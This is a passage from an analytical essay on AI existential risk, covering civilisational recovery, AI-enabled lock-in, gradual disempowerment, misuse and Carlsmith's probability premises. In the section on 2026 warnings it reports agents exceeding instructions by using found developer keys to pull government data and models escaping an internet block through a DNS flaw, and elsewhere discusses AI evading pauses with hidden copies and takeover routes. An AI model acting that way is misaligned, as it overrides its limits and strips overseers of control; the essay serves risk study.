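If the chance of recovery is 5% in every century, the chance of still not having recovered after 100 centuries is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. This chance keeps falling towards zero, so recovery is practically certain eventually.

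For a small *r*, 1 − *r* is close to *e*^(−*r*), so the product is close to *e* raised to minus the sum of the *r*s. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of never recovering is zero. The damage can therefore be permanent only if the chance of recovery shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay finite. The table compares three patterns that all start at 5%.

| Chance of recovery in successive centuries | No recovery after 10,000 years | After 1 million years | After 1 billion years | Ever |
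|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%… | 0.6% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.7%, 1.25%… (5% divided by the number of the century) | 77% | 61% | 43% | 0 |
| 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.6%… (halving each time) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the chance of recovery shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to make the loss permanent. There is still a 43% chance of no recovery for a billion years, which is roughly how long the Earth will remain habitable, so for practical purposes that is as bad as never recovering. A dictatorship that lasted a million years and then fell would be horrific for everyone who lived under it, but it would take up only 0.1% of that billion years.

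Uncertainty about the pattern matters more than the starting figure. Someone who is 90% confident in the top row and 10% confident in the bottom row should put the chance of permanent loss at 9%, all of which comes from the bottom row. If 10,000 years then passed without a recovery, their confidence in the bottom row should rise to about 94%.

### Recovering from a collapse

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, about 80 million would be left. Growing at 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year it would take about 4,600 years, which is still very short compared with the time available.

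Rebuilding an industrial economy could be harder than rebuilding the population. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors could start it again, and they would already have domesticated crops. The Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread, so there is less evidence that it would happen again. Earlier generations would also have used up the most accessible coal and oil. In *Out of the Ashes* (2015), the astrobiologist Lewis Dartnell wrote that industrialising without coal would be very difficult at best, but described a possible route using charcoal and renewable power. Survivors would have some advantages too, including books and scrap metal.

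Grey and Segerie base their view that permanent collapse is extremely improbable on work by Luisa Rodriguez. She considered catastrophes that killed most people, destroyed infrastructure and disrupted the climate, and argued that the survivors would probably still avoid extinction. If they survived the first few decades, they would have time to try to rebuild, though they might not succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that recovery doesn't have to mean restoring today's institutions or technologies.

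The main danger during a long recovery is that something else kills the survivors first. Ord put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If survivors faced that risk and had a 5% chance of recovering each century, the chance that a natural disaster ended humanity before it recovered would be only about 0.2%. If they were 100 times as vulnerable, the chance would be about one in six.

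None of this research covers a collapse in which an opponent tries to prevent recovery. An argument that AI would cause a permanent collapse is therefore much stronger if the AI system would still be running afterwards and have a reason to keep people from rebuilding. Otherwise, the evidence favours eventual recovery.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

A loss of power differs from a collapse because whoever holds the power may try to keep it. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that if AI could do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue that this is technically feasible, but say much less about how likely anybody is to do it.

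Their argument starts with the reasons why past regimes changed or fell.

| Source of change | Past example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A single dominant power |
| Ageing and death | New leaders took communist states in new directions | AI systems that do not age |
| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | Inventing nearly everything possible, or halting research |
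| Coups and revolts | Armies turned against their rulers | Loyal AI soldiers, police and officials |

These causes may not be equally important. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

An institution would first have to preserve its goals. It could store them in an AI system and keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Comparing the copies would also correct small errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the chance that most of them get it wrong is about 0.03%. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million. If the institution kept adding copies, the chance of such an error could shrink as quickly as the bottom row of the earlier table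 requires.

Copying does less to prevent changes that come from learning. An AI system has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning might alter its goals. If every copy learns the same misleading lesson, they will all agree on the wrong answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original system for each difficult decision, giving several copies the same facts in different orders, and investigating any disagreement. A very cautious institution could also forbid new philosophy, or halt technological progress, so that its systems never faced an unfamiliar question.

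The institution would then have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Loyal AI systems could watch every citizen and do all the essential work, so the population could not threaten it with a strike. In 2022, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and Finnveden and colleagues expected it to become much cheaper. They saw alien civilisations as the main outside threat that the institution could not prevent.

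Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, but are less sure about keeping goals from drifting. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found every source of drift. To have better than even odds of lasting a million years, an institution would need a chance of failure below about 1 in 14,000 per century, or about 1 in 14 million to last a billion years. No human institution has lasted long enough to provide evidence about such small risks.

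Holden Karnofsky identified lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, though it could not supply a track record. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which space colonies vary and compete, so the most successful colonisers replace the others. A dominant institution could prevent this only if it controlled who left the Earth, or if every colony kept the original goals.

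MacAskill thinks lasting control could arise even if no single power ruled the world. If defending a star system were much easier than attacking it, whoever settled it first might keep it indefinitely. Rulers could also design new beings, including AI systems, to support the regime, and would then have little need to spy on them.

The regime would not need all these methods on its first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each stage had a 5% chance of failing, the regime would have a 25% chance of completing 27 stages, which would together last more than a billion years. But it would still fall eventually if the risk stayed at 5% per stage. To last forever, it would also have to reduce that risk from one stage to the next.

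These arguments apply more directly to a human dictatorship with obedient AI than to a takeover by misaligned AI. Finnveden and colleagues assume that somebody has learned how to give AI systems lasting goals, and leave aside whether stable institutions would be possible after a misaligned system took over. Such a system would itself have to learn how to give its successors lasting goals. If it failed, people would not necessarily regain power. AI systems might keep replacing one another for millions of years without control ever returning to people, so human disempowerment could be permanent even if no single regime was.

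Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI does not by itself cause permanent loss. People may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them and institutions that can change the arrangement. An argument that the loss would be permanent has to explain how all of these would disappear.

### The value of keeping options open

Keeping an option open has extra value if people expect to learn more before they use it, so economists have a reason to be careful about actions that nobody can undo. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* and called it the "irreversibility effect".

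Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. If it built now, the dam would earn £1 million while ecologists finish surveying the valley. There is a 60% chance that the valley is ordinary and the dam is worth a further £10 million, and a 40% chance that the valley is irreplaceable and the dam causes a net loss of £10 million.

| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | £3 million |
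| Wait, then build without using the survey | £2 million |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is ordinary | £6 million |

A government that ignored the survey would build at once. But waiting for the results is worth £4 million more than waiting without them, which is enough to make waiting the better choice. The argument holds even if the government does not dislike risk, as long as it learns something useful from the survey. If the survey would settle nothing, waiting would only lose £1 million.

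The same reasoning can count against precautions. A government that spends heavily on clean power stations cannot get all its money back if warming turns out to be mild. Developers can end a temporary pause in AI research, but a permanent ban might need a world authority powerful enough to lock in other things as well. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse kind of lock-in. Delay can also cause permanent harm, such as the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A pause that let them get ahead could have irreversible effects if they used the technology to entrench themselves.

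The effect therefore favours the action that is easier to reverse. For example, a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall every copy.

A model's published weights, like carbon dioxide, long outlast the decision to release them. Carbon dioxide declines slowly by itself, and people could in principle remove it, but a copied file does not decay. However, an old model may become less dangerous as people build better defences, while the warming effect of carbon dioxide does not go out of date. Withholding the weights usually keeps more options open, because the company can still publish them later. The case for withholding them is weaker if secrecy would help one company or government gain power that nobody could later take away.

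### Will warnings allow people to correct mistakes?

Many people expect smaller incidents to reveal the dangers of AI in time to fix them. Events in 2026 gave this view some support. On 18 August, OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal cyber testing. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

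More problems emerged in September, when Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get government data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

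OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after experimental models got through a block on internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the models had exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI then moved its most advanced training to environments with no live internet connection. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

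Anthropic acted without an incident to prompt it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

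The six-week delay in pretraining may slow dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because other research continues in the meantime. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that it will set them back by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. His estimate does not measure how much safer the extra six weeks might make the next model.

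Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days as a starting point for the law. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

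Whether such delays are long enough depends on how much people still need to learn. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and that such a slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver should stop. Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

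The pauses show that companies can interrupt valuable work and change their methods, sometimes within two weeks. They are weaker evidence that everyone could stop together. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the world lacked the technical and political tools to slow the whole field deliberately. Condon reported that President Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

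We also learn little from them about correcting a much stronger system. OpenAI controlled the computers on which it paused work, and there is no sign that any model tried to prevent the pause. If a system had hidden copies of itself elsewhere, as Carlsmith feared it might, developers could not count on controlling the computers it ran on or on the system letting them pause it.

Attempts to pause today's models would probably succeed whether or not people could correct stronger ones. Suppose someone thinks stronger models are equally likely to be correctable or not, and expects successful pauses today with 95% probability if they are and 90% if they aren't. Seeing those pauses should raise their confidence that stronger models are correctable only from 50% to about 51%. A realistic test in which a capable model tried to evade a halt order would be more informative, especially if the model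 could not tell that it was being tested.

Even a perfect record of pauses would mostly be evidence about preventing a catastrophe, not about recovering from one. People might have to recover without the computers, laboratories and governments that had made the earlier corrections possible. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions may support both prevention and recovery, so a disaster that they failed to prevent could also leave them unable to help with recovery. Preparations such as secure backups, food stocks and ways to run essential services without AI would therefore have to be in place beforehand.

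## Can AI be an existential danger without stable goals or fast growth?

Stable goals and fast growth matter most when the danger is a misaligned AI system that seizes power. Other dangers involve no such system. AI failures could gradually weaken a society, people could hand over their influence to AI a little at a time, or somebody could use AI as a weapon. If any of these could end in an existential catastrophe, neither premise is strictly necessary.

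### Many small failures

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

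Her account of how this could happen draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as a mistake by an automated trading program. It spreads through connections, as when one failed power station overloads the others. Feedback then makes it worse. For example, a government might respond to resistance to surveillance by increasing surveillance, which provokes more resistance. Beyond a certain threshold, even a small shock can abruptly change the whole system, much as glass under increasing pressure suddenly shatters.

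Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs, and fake evidence has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and hospitals and communications fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

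This story works even if no AI system has a lasting goal and capabilities never jump, but it does depend on there being a threshold. Kasirzadeh assumes that thresholds exist and leaves their values to other research. She also says that nobody yet knows how the different feedback loops interact.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose AI does 4 points of new damage to a society's resilience every year, and people repair a fixed share of the damage left from earlier years. The table shows when the society would collapse.

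| Share of old damage repaired each year | Threshold of 35 points | Threshold of 60 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 9 | Year 15 |
| 5% | Year 12 | Year 28 |
| 10% | Year 20 | Never |
| 20% | Never | Never |

The same yearly damage can lead to collapse within a decade or not at all. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh for using only feedback that makes the danger worse. Societies notice problems and respond to them, so the top row of the table is unrealistic. But their responses don't always fix the problems, and nobody has measured which of the other rows is most realistic.

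To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. This explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. Her scenario does give one reason to expect a slower recovery, since survivors would have to rebuild with badly damaged institutions and trust. But no opponent would be left to stop them from rebuilding. Accumulation is therefore a stronger argument for a global catastrophe than for an existential one.

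### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to existential danger that does not require a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, and partly because these institutions depend on human work and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

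In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money mainly because companies need their work. If AI could do nearly all of that work better and more cheaply, companies that kept using people would lose to those that switched to AI. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make it harder to stop relying on AI.

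Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment threatens people's survival. Whether relative disempowerment is existential depends on the value judgement about comfortable but powerless lives.

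Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. But even these states need some people. Strikes by oil workers helped to bring down the Shah of Iran in 1979, and his government fell when the army declared itself neutral. A government with automated oil fields and AI soldiers would face neither problem.

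Culture has depended on people too. An idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same personality with little prompting.

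Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they rely on a government that does not need them. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

All of this could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did exactly what its owner asked. Making individual systems follow instructions would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

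### Could ownership, law or protest protect people?

One objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that some people would still own capital and keep receiving income from it after wages had disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Benjamin Millidge, who notes that England's landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position.

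Suppose a group owns half an economy's wealth, and its assets grow by 3% a year while total wealth grows by 10%. After 30 years the group is 2.4 times as rich, but its share has fallen to 7%. This would not happen if its members owned a broad selection of AI companies and reinvested enough of the profits. Ownership could therefore protect people with the right assets, as long as somebody enforces their property rights, but it does nothing for people who own very little.

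Another objection is that people would keep their political power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal about liability for AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue but think they could matter less if politicians relied on AI to write, interpret and enforce the law.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to work out when people would keep enough leverage. Let *x* be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let θ (theta) be the fraction of its full output that AI could produce without people, and let γ (gamma) be the loss people could inflict if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of that same output. AI that does not care about people will leave them that well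 off only if

*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose people need 20% of resources. If AI could produce 70% of its output without them and they could inflict no losses, it would lose 30% by doing without them, so a good deal is possible. If AI could produce 95% without them, it would lose only 5%, too little for such a deal. Laws with penalties worth 20% of output would raise the loss to 25%. But if AI's output then grew tenfold and the penalties stayed the same size, they would be worth only 2% of output, and people would no longer have enough leverage.

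This formula does not include the speed of progress. People lose their leverage once AI hardly needs them and they can no longer inflict enough harm, whether that takes five years or a hundred. Mohseni assumes that both will happen as AI becomes more capable, but does not prove it. People could keep their leverage if new kinds of work that only they can do keep appearing.

Even then, the benefits might go to a few people. If many groups can supply what AI needs, they will undercut one another, so only whoever controls something nobody else can provide, such as advanced chips, will have leverage. Mohseni also accepts that AI could leave people alone if it wanted nothing they had. And if AI remains a tool, the formula describes the people who control it, and everyone else's future depends on how much those people care about them.

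People might also fight back. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave out most of the conflict that new technology provokes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so they are unlikely to follow the same path.

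Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest, and warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that do not. Resistance could fail for these reasons, but permanent disempowerment requires it to fail everywhere and for good. A single powerful country that kept its people in charge could offer a way back for others, so the thesis depends heavily on competition between countries being strong enough to prevent any powerful country from doing so.

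### When a person intends the harm

In the third route, a person supplies the harmful goal. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can cause severe harm with AI systems that have little autonomy, including systems that work exactly as intended. The usual example is an engineered pandemic. The system only has to give useful help for as long as the attacker needs it, and how quickly it gained that ability does not matter.

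*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time, with their safety filters switched off.

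Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues combined all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

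The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. So few people finished that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case, since later models and more experienced users could do better. But the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

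AI companies have since made more worrying judgements about stronger models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached its lower risk threshold, for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for help with novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden increase in danger before it happened. Both thresholds concern what models could help people do, and neither is a forecast of extinction.

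Some invented numbers can illustrate how much less likely extinction is than a pandemic. Suppose that over a decade there is a 10% chance that a determined group tries to cause a pandemic, a 1% chance that it makes a working weapon if it tries, a 10% chance that the weapon then causes a global pandemic, and a 1% chance that such a pandemic kills everyone.

| Chance that the group makes a working weapon | Chance of a global pandemic | Chance of extinction |
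|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1.4% | 1.4 in 10,000 | 1.4 in 1 million |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

AI that turned novices into experts would make both a pandemic and extinction 50 times as likely, but extinction would still be 100 times less likely than a pandemic. To narrow that gap, AI would have to help somebody make a weapon much more likely to leave no survivors. The threshold for novel weapons therefore matters more to the existential argument, though the threshold for known weapons already matters a great deal to anyone worried about serious harm.

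Unlike a misaligned AI system, a group that released a pathogen might die in the pandemic, and probably could not search the world for survivors or stop them from rebuilding. Misuse could also lead to permanent disempowerment if a dictator used obedient AI to stay in power forever.

### What replaces the missing premises

Each route manages without stable AI goals and fast growth, but only by relying on something else.

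| Route | What replaces stable goals | What replaces fast growth | What would make the loss permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Many unrelated failures that weaken the same institutions | Damage that builds up faster than people repair it | Survivors never manage to rebuild |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition that keeps rewarding people for handing over control | AI that eventually does nearly everything people do, however long that takes | People lose every means of regaining influence |
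| Engineered pandemic | An attacker who wants to kill everyone | AI that is capable enough to help, and defences that fail | Nobody survives |

Competition can take the place of stable goals because it works on whole populations of AI systems. Mohseni imagines some systems that leave a share of their resources to people and others that keep everything. If systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, the selfish ones will take over unless penalties cost them, on average, more than they gain by being selfish. If the generous systems give away 20%, and monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30% of their resources, the selfish systems lose only 15% on average and still spread faster. The penalty for those caught would have to exceed 40% to prevent this. No system needs to protect its goals for this to happen, but selfish systems must pass on their behaviour to the copies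 that replace them.

Neither stable goals nor fast growth is therefore necessary for every existential argument about AI, but irreversible harm is. Without irreversibility, the three routes would lead to a collapse that ends, a loss of influence that people later reverse, and a pandemic whose survivors rebuild.

### More time but fewer alarms

Unlike a sudden takeover, slow routes give people years or decades to change course, but it may be hard to tell when they should act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a danger without a single responsible agent or defining event. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each transfer of work to AI agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled, even as the transfers together leave people with less and less influence.

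Suppose people lose 3% of their remaining influence every year, and would demand a change only if they lost more than 5% in one year. They would never react, yet after 30 years they would have only 40% of their original influence. If they had agreed at the start to act once they had lost a fifth of it, they would act in the eighth year, while they still had most of their influence.

Accumulation produces visible incidents, but each may look like an ordinary failure. Grey and Segerie note that a sudden systemic collapse has an identifiable trigger, although the weakness behind it builds up earlier. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the best opportunities to prevent the collapse have passed by the time of the blackout. Misuse offers clearer moments to act, since a failed attack or a worrying test result can prompt new defences. However, a successful attack might leave very little time to respond.

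People may also lose the skills they need to take back control. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how human abilities decline when people rely on AI, and predicts a threshold beyond which they do not fully recover. Existing evidence supports the model's rates of decline, but not yet the threshold. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, much as American aviation regulators encourage pilots to fly by hand.

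Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. These figures could serve as the warning that a gradual process lacks, if people decide in advance what levels would make them act. In Mohseni's model, people can bargain for binding limits on AI only while they still have bargaining power, which is a reason to choose those levels early.

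## How far do the probability estimates move when each premise changes?

Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to reach his estimate of about 5%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so a premise is more decisive than the others only if reasonable people can disagree more about its probability. A premise that everyone considers about 80% likely can't explain much disagreement about the total, but one that some people put at 5% and others at 90% can change the total eighteenfold.

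The table varies one of Carlsmith's premises at a time and holds the other five fixed. The ranges are invented and are widest for the two premises that seem most open to dispute.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Range tried | Total risk | Highest total divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 50–99% | 4.0–7.8% | 2 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 60–99% | 3.9–6.4% | 1.7 |
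| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 10–90% | 1.3–11.6% | 9 |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40–90% | 3.2–7.1% | 2.3 |
| 5. It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5–90% | 0.6–11.6% | 18 |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 60–99% | 3.2–5.4% | 1.7 |

Other ranges would give a different ranking. Someone who expected AI systems to run the world well might put premise 6 at 10%, which would cut the total to 0.5%. But increasing the probability of a premise that is already close to certain barely raises the total. Setting premise 6 to 100% would bring the total only to 5.4%, compared with 12.8% for premise 5.

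Some of the figures are also out of date. Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of 65% in 2021, but even Erdil's median date for full automation, 2040, is thirty years before Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Raising premise 1 to 95% increases the total to 7.5%.

In a rougher test of his own, Carlsmith got a total of about 1% from low-end numbers for the premises and about 40% from high-end numbers. The change in each premise doesn't have to be extreme to produce this gap, since six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, and six at 86% each multiply to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

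### Three premises spread over six numbers

None of Carlsmith's numbers measures goal stability, capability growth or irreversibility alone. Premise 3 comes closest to goal stability, because safe systems would be easier to build if training easily removed misaligned goals. Premises 4 and 5 also require the systems to keep seeking power throughout a takeover. Premise 1 covers how capable AI becomes by 2070, but the speed of growth mainly affects premises 4 and 5, since it determines how long people have to respond to early failures. Irreversibility is one of the two conditions in premise 5.

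Premise 5 was split earlier into an 80% chance of takeover and a 50% chance that the takeover is permanent. Lowering the chance of permanence to 10% reduces the total risk to 1%, and raising it to 100% increases the total risk to 10.3%.

Suppose slow capability growth would put premises 4 and 5 at 50% and 20%, and fast growth would put them at 80% and 60%. The total is then 2% with slow growth and 9.5% with fast growth.

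Suppose the six numbers were estimated assuming goal stability, meaning that a system keeps its goal until it has won. If the system instead had a 10% chance each year of switching to a harmless goal, a ten-year takeover would succeed only 35% as often, and the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.8%. If the takeover lasted a month, the total would stay at about 5.1%.

### Do long chains of premises mislead?

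Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's warning about a "multiple stage fallacy" and lists several ways estimates like his own could go wrong. One is that people hesitate to call any premise nearly certain, so adding premises lowers the final probability. Five premises at 80% each multiply to 33%, but ten multiply to 11%, even if the extra five only describe the same events in more detail.

Participants at a later workshop on Carlsmith's argument also pointed out that AI systems might gain power legally, or through a quiet coup, without first doing a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his total for power-seeking that does not fit his premises, though he considered such small differences noise.

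The most technical problem is that the premises may be correlated. Suppose that the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly, and that premises 3, 4 and 5 are all more likely if it handles AI badly.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world handles AI well | 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% |
| The world handles AI badly | 70% | 90% | 70% | 44% |
| Average | 40% | 65% | 40% | 22% |

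The averages for the separate premises are Carlsmith's own figures. Multiplying them gives a 10% chance that all three are true, but the correct figure is 22%. Using 22% and leaving the other premises unchanged gives a total risk of 11%, more than double his 5.1%.

The estimate for each premise should account for what the earlier premises, if true, would reveal about the world. If premise 3 is true, the world is probably handling AI badly, so premise 4 becomes 84% likely. If premise 4 is also true, premise 5 becomes 66% likely. Carlsmith meant his figures to include this kind of updating, and he gave it as a reason for thinking premise 4 fairly likely. It is unclear whether he or anyone else can imagine such a world well enough to update by the right amount.

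Soares reverses the chain, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive, so uncertainty about each of them makes disaster more likely. Someone who knows nothing about six independent steps and gives each a 50% chance would put the probability of catastrophe at 1.6% if catastrophe requires all six, but at 98.4% if survival requires all six.

Which chain is right depends on how the danger works. If any one reckless developer could destroy humanity, survival requires a long chain of successes, because every developer has to avoid the mistake. But humanity survived the Cold War without completing a fixed list of safety measures. If there are many ways to survive AI, an estimate that requires a particular set of successes understates the chance of survival.

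A shorter chain can overstate the risk by leaving out a step required for catastrophe. Without premise 5, Carlsmith's total would have been 12.8%. As a check, he rewrote the argument as a series of ways humanity might avoid catastrophe, once with three steps and once with six. Both versions gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of his original premises.

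### The typical result and the average result

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that might change its estimates of AI risk. One entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argued that people had overestimated the danger by ignoring how uncertain they were about each step.

The survey covered 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but assumed that advanced AI would arrive, and an extra question separated out disasters that someone deliberately told AI to cause. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

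A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The headline result was a risk of about 1.6%. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, so the essay concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is that low. About 5% of the runs gave a risk of at least 50%.

The results cluster at the low end because a high answer cannot make up for a very low one. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Replacing one of them with 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, and changing another to 100% raises it only to 1.3%.

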